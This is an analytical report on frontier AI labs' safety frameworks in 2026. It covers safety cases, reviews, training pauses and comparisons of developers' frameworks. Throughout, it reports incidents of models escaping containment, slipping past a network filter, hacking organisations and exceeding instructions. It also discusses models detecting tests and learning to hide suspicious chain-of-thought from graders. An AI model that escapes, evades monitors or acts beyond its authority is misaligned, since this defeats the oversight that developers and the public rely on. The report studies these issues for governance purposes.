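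These layers reduce the risk a great deal if they fail independently. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a run produces a model inclined to misbehave, a 5 percent chance that such a model escapes its containment, and a 10 percent chance that the monitors miss it. The chance of all three is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at avoiding notice. If the monitors miss half of such escapes, the risk rises to one in 400. A developer therefore has to test the layers together. In its November 2026 account, OpenAI describes something close to this, with teams of its strongest models continuously trying to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

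The hardest claim to support is a prediction of what the model will be like at the end of the run. In August, OpenAI used smaller training runs to gather evidence of alignment before going ahead with its largest one. This is sensible, but like the old compute-based safety buffer, it works only if models change gradually with scale. A safety case could partly allow for sudden changes by requiring the developer to stop and update the evidence at fixed points during the run.

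卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI intends to review these cases. After a team completes its case, another employee looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors are to have enough access to check the claims. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must begin its plan for pausing every affected run.

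The individual veto is the strongest part of this process because it lets a single executive stop the run, at least on paper, while the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The guidelines also make the senior leader in charge of a run answerable for its safety case, and OpenAI plans to consider this in performance reviews.

OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Aircraft engineers have decades of data on how metal fails, but nobody has comparable data for a new model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also finds significant limitations in how AI alignment researchers have adapted safety cases.

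OpenAI has started requiring safety cases before settling how strong their arguments must be. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that, by November, OpenAI required researchers to link every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. This ensures that someone has argued that each such job is safe, but a weak argument could still be approved.

### Reviews between stages, and what they cost

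OpenAI's November account extends the reviews beyond training to internal use and release. In each review, OpenAI assesses both the model and its safeguards.

The evidence OpenAI needs changes as the model gains access to more systems and data. During research, OpenAI assumes it cannot fully rely on the model's alignment, so its safety argument depends mainly on containment and monitoring. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that once employees start using the model, they may let it reach the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages. Containment then offers less protection, so OpenAI needs better evidence that the model will respect restrictions and keep private data private.

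The account is less clear about who makes the decision. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and that the Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. Staff could therefore approve a move from research to internal use without the group's review.

These checks use a good deal of compute, but OpenAI's 20 percent estimate for monitoring applies only to the inference compute it monitors. In reinforcement learning, some of the compute goes into generating the model's attempts, which is inference, and some into adjusting the weights. If inference accounts for a share s of a run, monitoring all of it adds

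0.20 × s

to the run's total. With s at 60 percent, the addition is 12 percent. If pretraining had used as much compute as the whole reinforcement learning run, monitoring would add only 6 percent to the two together. OpenAI's attacks on its own containment, its evaluations and its smaller trial runs use further compute. Free Press Journal also reported that the company was putting more compute into understanding how its models reason and act.

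A cost of this size would probably not deter a large developer by itself. The delays matter more, because a review can hold up a model for weeks while competitors continue. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

### Where the evidence is weak

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. Once a model answers everything correctly, the test can't measure the model's full ability or whether the next model is better. Some biology tests are close to this point. Muse Spark scored 97.3 percent on a test of working with genetic sequences, and GPT-5.4 scored 96.5 percent.

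OpenAI responded with newer problems and expert trials. This works for a while, but the recent flaws used in its private test will soon be old, and a later model may learn about them in training. Private tests also make it harder for outsiders to compare developers. A company that scales its models probably has to budget for replacing its tests regularly, as it does for chips.

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that Muse Spark showed the highest rate of awareness of being tested that it had observed. Meta examined 20 evaluations and found evidence that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in three. Meta said that none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch, and that the problem appeared mainly in external evaluations with publicly available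 materials. In Meta's own tests of dangerous capabilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested.

This reply is only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. When Meta prompted models to recognise evaluations, Muse Spark scored 42.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.4. Meta admits that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

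Developers therefore read a model's written reasoning, known as its *chain of thought*, for signs that it has noticed a test or is planning to cheat. This reasoning is useful evidence only if training has not taught the model to leave those signs out. If an automated grader penalises suspicious thoughts in the reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing them down while continuing to act on them. Under OpenAI's guidelines, automated graders should not see the reasoning, and developers should block a run if the model recognises tests too often.

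OpenAI had already broken this rule by accident. It disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some of the training of recent models, but argued from its own evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

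Incomplete elicitation is harder to detect because testers do not know which capabilities they have missed. Meta's comparison of biological skills has no scores for Claude Opus 4.6 because that model refused too many questions. Developers can avoid this problem by testing versions of their own models that do not refuse, but the tests may still be too easy or too short.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a related gap. Limited use by staff of a model trained for long tasks exposed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. A model that works for much longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole task and then restored limited access. The company sees the episode as support for releasing models gradually and learning from their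 use. That approach is reasonable when the failures are small, but the most dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to attack critical systems, still need thorough tests before employees get the model.

These difficulties leave room for judgement, usually by the developer, which chooses the tests, decides which models to compare, interprets doubtful results and approves its own safeguards. In the announcement that designated Astra as Critical, OpenAI also concluded that its protections were sufficient for release. Both conclusions may be correct, but OpenAI reached them while preparing to sell the model.

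OpenAI relies partly on the dissenting report and the individual veto, and has brought in outside assessors to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The internal checks are weaker, because an employee who writes a dissenting report still works for the executives who will read it. If OpenAI published the dissent with its decision, removing security details where necessary, outsiders could see which objections those executives had overruled and why.

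## Have the frameworks slowed or stopped training?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training or releases in 2026, for periods of days to months. Only one of these slowdowns, OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra, clearly resulted from a written capability threshold. In the other cases, the company was reacting to an incident or its managers chose to wait. Under the early frameworks, a rule written in advance was supposed to stop training before anything went wrong.

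### The promise to pause

Anthropic made the clearest promise to pause training. Its 2023 policy required a pause if a test triggered a warning before the next level of security was ready, and version 2.2 kept a similar rule. TIME's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic* describes the policy as a voluntary constraint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped it would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation.

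In the summer of 2022, before Anthropic had a scaling framework, Amodei decided not to release the first version of Claude and to keep testing it inside the company. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and TIME writes that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Cautious managers can therefore delay a model even when no framework requires it, so a framework adds something only if it makes a company wait when its managers would rather not.

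Anthropic's pause clause is not publicly known to have slowed or stopped training. The company came closest to a pause in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections. In 2023 it had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, before training a model that needed ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not fully done so. By then, Anthropic's policy described the capabilities that would require ASL-4, but not the detailed tests meant to warn of them.

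Anthropic had dropped the requirement two months before the release. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an even earlier revision that had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy that readers had to open from its version history, but the main list of revisions did not mention it explicitly.

The promise also had exceptions from the start. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.2 had a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall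 danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic made something like that exception the normal rule in version 3.0. Its main reason was that stopping alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

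The condition about a lead may seldom apply. Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lead of a few months does not count as significant, the condition will almost never oblige Anthropic to wait. If it does, Anthropic would have to wait only until a rival had nearly caught up. Either way, Anthropic estimates the size of its own lead.

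Critics can fairly say that Anthropic broke a promise. People relied on the original commitment. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Anthropic then withdrew the commitment just as its models were becoming harder to clear. It would be unfair to say that the company broke its rules, because it had always been free to revise its policy and had warned that it might lower its safeguards in response to a rival.

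In the same essay, Amodei calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he also commits Anthropic to stopping if it comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects to notice if AI cannot be built safely. The objection is strong because Amodei attaches no threshold or test to the commitment.

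OpenAI's clause about competitors keeps the original requirements as the default and applies only after a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Outsiders can see a release more easily than they can judge a developer's lead, which is partly a private estimate. But one such release by any frontier developer would be enough to trigger the clause, and OpenAI decides whether the other company's safeguards are comparable. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it described its new safeguards on 18 August 2026, and the changes it announced that day were all stricter.

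### The slowdowns of 2026

| When | Developer | What it held back | How long | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Claude Mythos | About four months | Management's choice |
| July | OpenAI | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | Restored case by case | Incident |
| By 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Incident and early test results on Astra |
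| From 7 August | OpenAI | Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Varied by workload | Written threshold |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Start of the hold not public | Management's choice |
| Summer | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Incident |
| September | OpenAI | Training and tool use with its most capable models | Reportedly eleven days | Incident |
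| October (planned release) | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Management's choice |
| Autumn | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models, and full internal use of one | Open-ended for the releases | Management's choice |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Management's choice |

The last column involves some judgement, because a company that has just had a serious incident is more likely to be cautious the following month.

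### What made OpenAI slow down

The Astra restrictions are the best evidence that a framework can slow development. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on the model until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called this one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development for security reasons. OpenAI stated that Astra had not been involved in the attack on Hugging Face, so the restrictions were not a response to Astra's own behaviour.

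Even so, the threshold slowed Astra without stopping it. OpenAI wrote the missing safeguards for Critical models during August, and by the 18th some Astra training and evaluations met them and could continue. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the secure environments first, which was sensible because that work was needed to make the rest of the training safer.

The other August measures went beyond the framework. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload separately. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and used the time to attack its own research environments and extend its monitoring.

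OpenAI attributed this slower pace to the attack and the preliminary evidence about Astra, and said that rapid progress in its own research had made the work more urgent. According to Axios, it stressed to reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. That is probably true of the programme as a whole, but OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models below Critical within weeks of a public failure, and no written rule required it to. The pause covered only one stage of training, for models that OpenAI meant to deploy, so it was narrower than some headlines suggested.

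OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It did not publish the run's planned start date, so outsiders know only that the hold lasted at least ten days after the announcement. The hold seems to have been a good management decision. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before taking a larger step, although its framework had no alignment threshold that the run could have crossed.

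The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to something its models had already done. The pause reportedly lasted eleven days.

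News emerged on 28 September that OpenAI had also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no High or Critical level for a model that exceeds its instructions. Management made a good decision in withholding a valuable product, but the company had never written a threshold for the danger that prompted it, which is a weakness in the framework.

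### What made Anthropic slow down

Anthropic's first long delay of the year was to a model's release. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held back Claude Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay that quotes his post, adds that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Withholding a release reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but it does little to stop those who gain access without authorisation.

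The summer pauses followed breaches. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and tools with which a model practises) for several weeks. Like OpenAI in July, Anthropic stopped the activity that had gone wrong, or that looked most likely to go wrong next, while it repaired the controls.

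Anthropic's autumn measures came with Amodei's second essay on pacing. In the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The second essay describes several delays that news reports tended to merge. Its six-week delay applies to the pretraining of the next model, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, instead presents the six weeks as a postponement of the latest model's public release.

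The pause in general releases is separate and has no fixed length. Amodei explained that the classifiers Anthropic uses to detect misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had still released models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, another of its most capable lines. Those updates came out on 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

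The pretraining delay is the most unusual item in the table because it postponed training before there was a model to test. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it could then meet. It moved the start of the run from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. He cited the new standard rather than a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the delay was a management decision.

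Anthropic has described how it is using the delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others. It had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It was also cleaning up its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments. Most of this engineering work is too slow to finish in the week after a worrying test result, which is a good reason to decide on such a delay before training begins.

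### The developers that did not slow

Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 frontier models released between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build their own successors. This is what worries Amodei most. On 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google also disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May.

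According to Tech Trenches, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed in July a gate with outside testing for frontier models. A developer can support a rule for everyone and still decline to slow down alone, which has also been roughly Anthropic's position since version 3.0 of its framework.

Meta was more openly doubtful. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He seems to be arguing that developers can hold back particular models when they find a problem. This may be enough for problems that appear in tests before release, but it helps less with dangers during training. Meta had a warning in August, when a Muse model reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and hacked another company. Meta blamed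 a "misconfiguration" in the test, which an outside firm was running.

Incidents alone are a poor explanation for which companies paused training. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all had models break into other organisations' systems, but only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have paused training. Having a written framework explains the difference no better, since all four companies have one.

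### Can anyone check the delay?

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pretraining delay had happened. Anthropic never published the November date, and outsiders will not see the run begin. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to proceed. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January, but Anthropic is also free to end it whenever it chooses.

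A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to use its computing power for their later training anyway, in which case a gap before the next pretraining run would be part of the normal cycle. Watching the data centres would not settle this, because the chips would be busy with reinforcement learning, experiments or customers' requests, which look much like pretraining from outside.

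Amodei's dates imply that, if the delay is exactly six weeks and the new start falls in January, the original start date was between 20 and 30 November. The run was then at most ten days late when he announced the delay on 30 November, and most of the promised wait was still to come. A longer delay would imply an earlier original date. This isn't proof, but it suggests that Anthropic was mostly making a promise about the next few weeks rather than claiming credit for a pause that had already ended.

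The best evidence that the delay is real comes from Anthropic's share prospectus. Tech Trenches reports that in the prospectus, filed on 26 October ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic had already disclosed a recent decision to delay pretraining a new frontier base model "for more than a month" to guard against theft of its weights. The company listed this among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian report, confirms more generally that Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before the listing that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

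A false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal liability, and even Tech Trenches accepts on this basis that Anthropic postponed something. The filing also predates the essay by five weeks, so Amodei did not invent the delay to accompany his proposals for new laws. The prospectus is weaker evidence of why Anthropic delayed. A company may postpone a run because the chips are late or the code is not ready, and then use the extra weeks for security work. Anthropic gives security as the purpose in the prospectus, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway.

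Whistleblowers provide some protection against false claims. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post argued that if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead after such a public statement, someone inside would probably reveal it. A completely false claim would be hard to hide from hundreds of engineers, but an exaggerated one would be easier to hide because few employees may know both the original schedule and the reasons for changing it.

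Anthropic has let outside evaluators, including METR, into the company. They could easily compare the planned and actual start dates if Anthropic showed them its training schedule and let them publish the result. thezvi doubts that evaluators have yet received the full employee-like access the company promised.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a broader complaint about the September essay. He agreed with Amodei that competition pushes companies towards recklessness, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. The leading company has the most to lose from slowing down alone and the most to gain from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

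### What six weeks costs

Anthropic's main reply to the charge of an empty gesture is that delay sets a developer back against its competitors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If a developer leads by three months, six weeks is nearly half of its lead. If effective compute grows 15-fold to 30-fold a year, the rates used earlier, a competitor that keeps going will increase its own by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5 in that time.

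The progress lost to a delay also depends on how fast models are improving. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describes METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Six weeks in late 2026 would then equal about twelve weeks of progress at the previous year's rate. METR's range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3, so the equivalent could be about eight to eighteen weeks.

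In a footnote to the essay, which Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* summarises, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was continuing smaller-scale work and would recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Researchers can test new methods on small models during the wait, so the large run may be better when it starts. Anthropic can also keep selling its existing models. Moving more than 100 people away from other work may set the company back more than the delay does, especially if they stay in their new jobs after January.

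Anthropic's share price is a poor guide to what the six-week delay cost. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches, citing a rise of about 7 percent that morning, concluded that investors did not regard six weeks as a loss. But it acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons. If the prospectus had already disclosed the delay in October, investors also had no reason to value the shares lower because of it on 30 November.

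The evidence suggests that Anthropic did delay the run and that the delay hurts the company somewhat, though perhaps less than Amodei implies. Anthropic's current policy seems to require less than this of a developer only a few months ahead. But management could decide not to wait next time without breaking any rule, whereas under the 2023 policy it would at least have had to change the rules first.

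## How do the frameworks compare across developers?

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all have frameworks but behaved quite differently in 2026, so outsiders learn little from knowing only that a developer has one. Researchers therefore compare frameworks in more detail by listing the elements they share, grading each one against a rubric, or checking whether a company did what it had promised.

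The main features of seven large developers' frameworks are as follows.

| Developer and version | Trigger for an assessment | Domains | Evidence before or during training | Who decides | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Safety case for reinforcement learning (separate 2026 guidelines) | Chief executive or a delegate | Security audits; other checks optional |
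| Anthropic, July 2026 | Every three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | Biological and chemical, AI research, sabotage | None required before a run | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2.2) | Checks of procedure; reviews of Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | First outside release, then meaningful gains | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Mainly before release | An unnamed "governance function" | No audit |
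| Meta, April 2026 | New pretrained model or substantial change | Biological and chemical, cyber, loss of control | Forecast from similar models | Either of two named officials | No audit |
| xAI, August 2025 | Release of a model | Malicious use, loss of control | Mainly before release | Nobody named | Optional sharing with vetted testers |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Stages of development, then every six months | Weapons, cyber, autonomy | Screening during pretraining | Designated senior executives | No firm commitment |
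| Amazon, February 2025 | Stages of development and major updates | Weapons, cyber, AI research | Tests during training | Senior leadership | No outside check of safeguards |

The developers largely agree on which risks to worry about, but differ more on who may approve a dangerous model and whether anyone outside the company checks that decision. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its reviewers found that xAI had not given anyone defined authority to decide. They also could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of its executives.

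### Counting shared elements

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the twelve developers that had published a framework by December 2025. For each of nine elements, METR recorded which frameworks contained it and quoted the relevant passages.

| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updates | 12 |
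| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 |

If each element counts as one point, six developers score nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon scores eight, the start-up Magic seven and xAI six. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Naver each score five, and the Canadian developer Cohere scores four.

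Readers can easily verify a list like this by checking the quotations, and they can quickly see which elements a framework lacks. But the list doesn't distinguish firm commitments from weak ones, which is why six very different frameworks tie for first place. METR credits all twelve developers with some form of accountability, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that seven of them had made no commitment to internal audits.

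### Grading against a rubric

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. On each criterion, a framework receives 0 percent if it does not mention the subject, 50 percent for decent information with important gaps, and 100 percent for meeting the highest possible standard. Two more researchers then reviewed every score for consistency. The total gives equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

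Total scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 51 percent. The largest gap was in governance, where the median was 20 percent and the same approach would have earned 75 percent. Governance is also the easiest part to copy, because banks and airlines have had risk officers and auditors for decades, whereas nobody has an established method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

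Which company comes first depends on the equal weighting of the four dimensions. Anthropic scored 34 percent overall and OpenAI 33, with Anthropic ahead because of its governance score of 49 percent against OpenAI's 35. On the other three dimensions, OpenAI averaged about 33 percent and Anthropic about 29. OpenAI would lead if governance counted for less than about 19 percent of the total instead of 25. G42 came third with 24 percent, but would drop to fifth if governance were excluded. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework.

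The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard, which the study calls aspirational. The scores on single criteria are more informative. No developer scored above 10 percent for setting measurable limits on how often its misuse safeguards may fail, such as a rule that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to trick the model may succeed. Some of the ratings are already out of date. Meta's new framework now includes an example of such a limit, in the form of minimum refusal rates on a biology test. Anthropic got full marks for scheduling evaluations by both time and compute growth, but dropped that schedule in version 3.0, which the study does not grade.

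The July 2026 *AI Safety Index* is broader, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including documented harms and whistleblower protection. Only four indicators concern frameworks. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a company survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. Each was free to decide how to weigh the indicators within a domain, and the institute averaged their grades. The two sets of results are below.

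| Developer | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | 18% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | – | – |
| Magic | 11% | – | – |
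| Naver | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

The two methods give fairly similar results for the five developers they both cover, but differ on whether Meta or Google DeepMind is ahead. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta credit for its detailed threat scenarios and marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The index reviewers praised Google DeepMind for matching its security levels to an outside standard and thought Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks was inadequate. They also read a later version of Meta's framework than Stelling and colleagues did.

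A company's letter grade can stay the same despite a large change in its framework. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026, though between those dates it abandoned its pledge to pause. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel still gave Anthropic the best framework grade of any company. A small difference in score can also change the letter. OpenAI's average of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, and the index lists its grade as C in the scorecard and C+ in the text.

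Scores from different rubrics are not comparable. When the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence marked companies' early safety policies against UK government guidance, Google DeepMind scored 75 percent and Meta 48, even though Google DeepMind had not yet published a scaling framework. The 2024 comparison of Anthropic's first policy with similar guidance dates from the same period. Google DeepMind's 20 percent in the later study reflects a much stricter assessment and is not evidence that its practices had deteriorated.

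### One criterion, two careful graders

Stelling and colleagues ask whether a company must pause development until its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

A grader who cares most about firm obligations would score OpenAI much higher than xAI. OpenAI names a threshold and promises to stop there, so it might score 75 percent. xAI only reserves the right to act and doesn't define either of the adjectives it uses, so it might score 10 percent.

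Another grader might care more about which systems the company could stop. OpenAI's rule applies only at the Critical level and does not promise to withdraw a model that customers are already using, which is a serious omission if the danger appears only after release. xAI's wording covers shutting down a whole system. This grader would give both companies 50 percent because each has dealt with half the problem.

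The study gave both companies 50 percent, along with Anthropic and Meta, while calling xAI's commitment "heavily hedged". METR, by contrast, counts xAI among the developers with conditions for halting deployment but not among those with conditions for halting development. METR's reading seems better, because a right to shut down a system doesn't commit xAI to stop training one. The 50 percent score is also hard to reconcile with the study's rule that commitments worded with "may" score lower than those worded with "will".

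One such disagreement has little effect on the overall score. If all 65 criteria counted equally, a 40-point difference on one would change the total by about 0.6 points. But a grader who prefers firm wording will prefer it on dozens of criteria, so the differences add up instead of cancelling out. Together they could reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, which are only one point apart.

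### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, use affordance theory, the study of what an object lets people do, instead of giving a score. For each important passage in OpenAI's framework, they ask whether it demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action by the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

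They reach three main conclusions:

- OpenAI requests evaluations in three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement) but demands none. It gives no priority to evaluating 21 of the 24 risk categories in a database compiled at MIT.
- By dropping the "medium" level, OpenAI encourages the release of models with medium capability for severe harm, without additional safeguards. It had already released its o1 model with medium ratings for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion.
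- The chief executive, or a delegate, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, decides its resources, and may reject its advice or act without it.

The third conclusion is the strongest because it follows directly from the text. The Future of Life Institute makes the same complaint and recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the group. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines partly address the complaint by letting individual senior leaders veto a reinforcement learning run.

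Many of the 21 neglected categories, such as environmental harm and unfair discrimination, are outside the purpose of a framework about catastrophes, so the count is less damaging than it sounds. The finding that OpenAI's framework demands nothing also depends partly on the premise that the framework is only a PDF file, which can't compel anyone. By that standard no voluntary policy guarantees anything, so the method can't distinguish a carefully drafted framework from a careless one.

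The rating of OpenAI's board safety committee depends heavily on the standard used. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 percent for board oversight because the board may reverse management's decisions. Coggins and colleagues class the same oversight as only a request for accountability. The board formally has the power to reverse decisions, but the framework doesn't require the board to use it.

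### Smaller developers, Chinese developers and those with no framework

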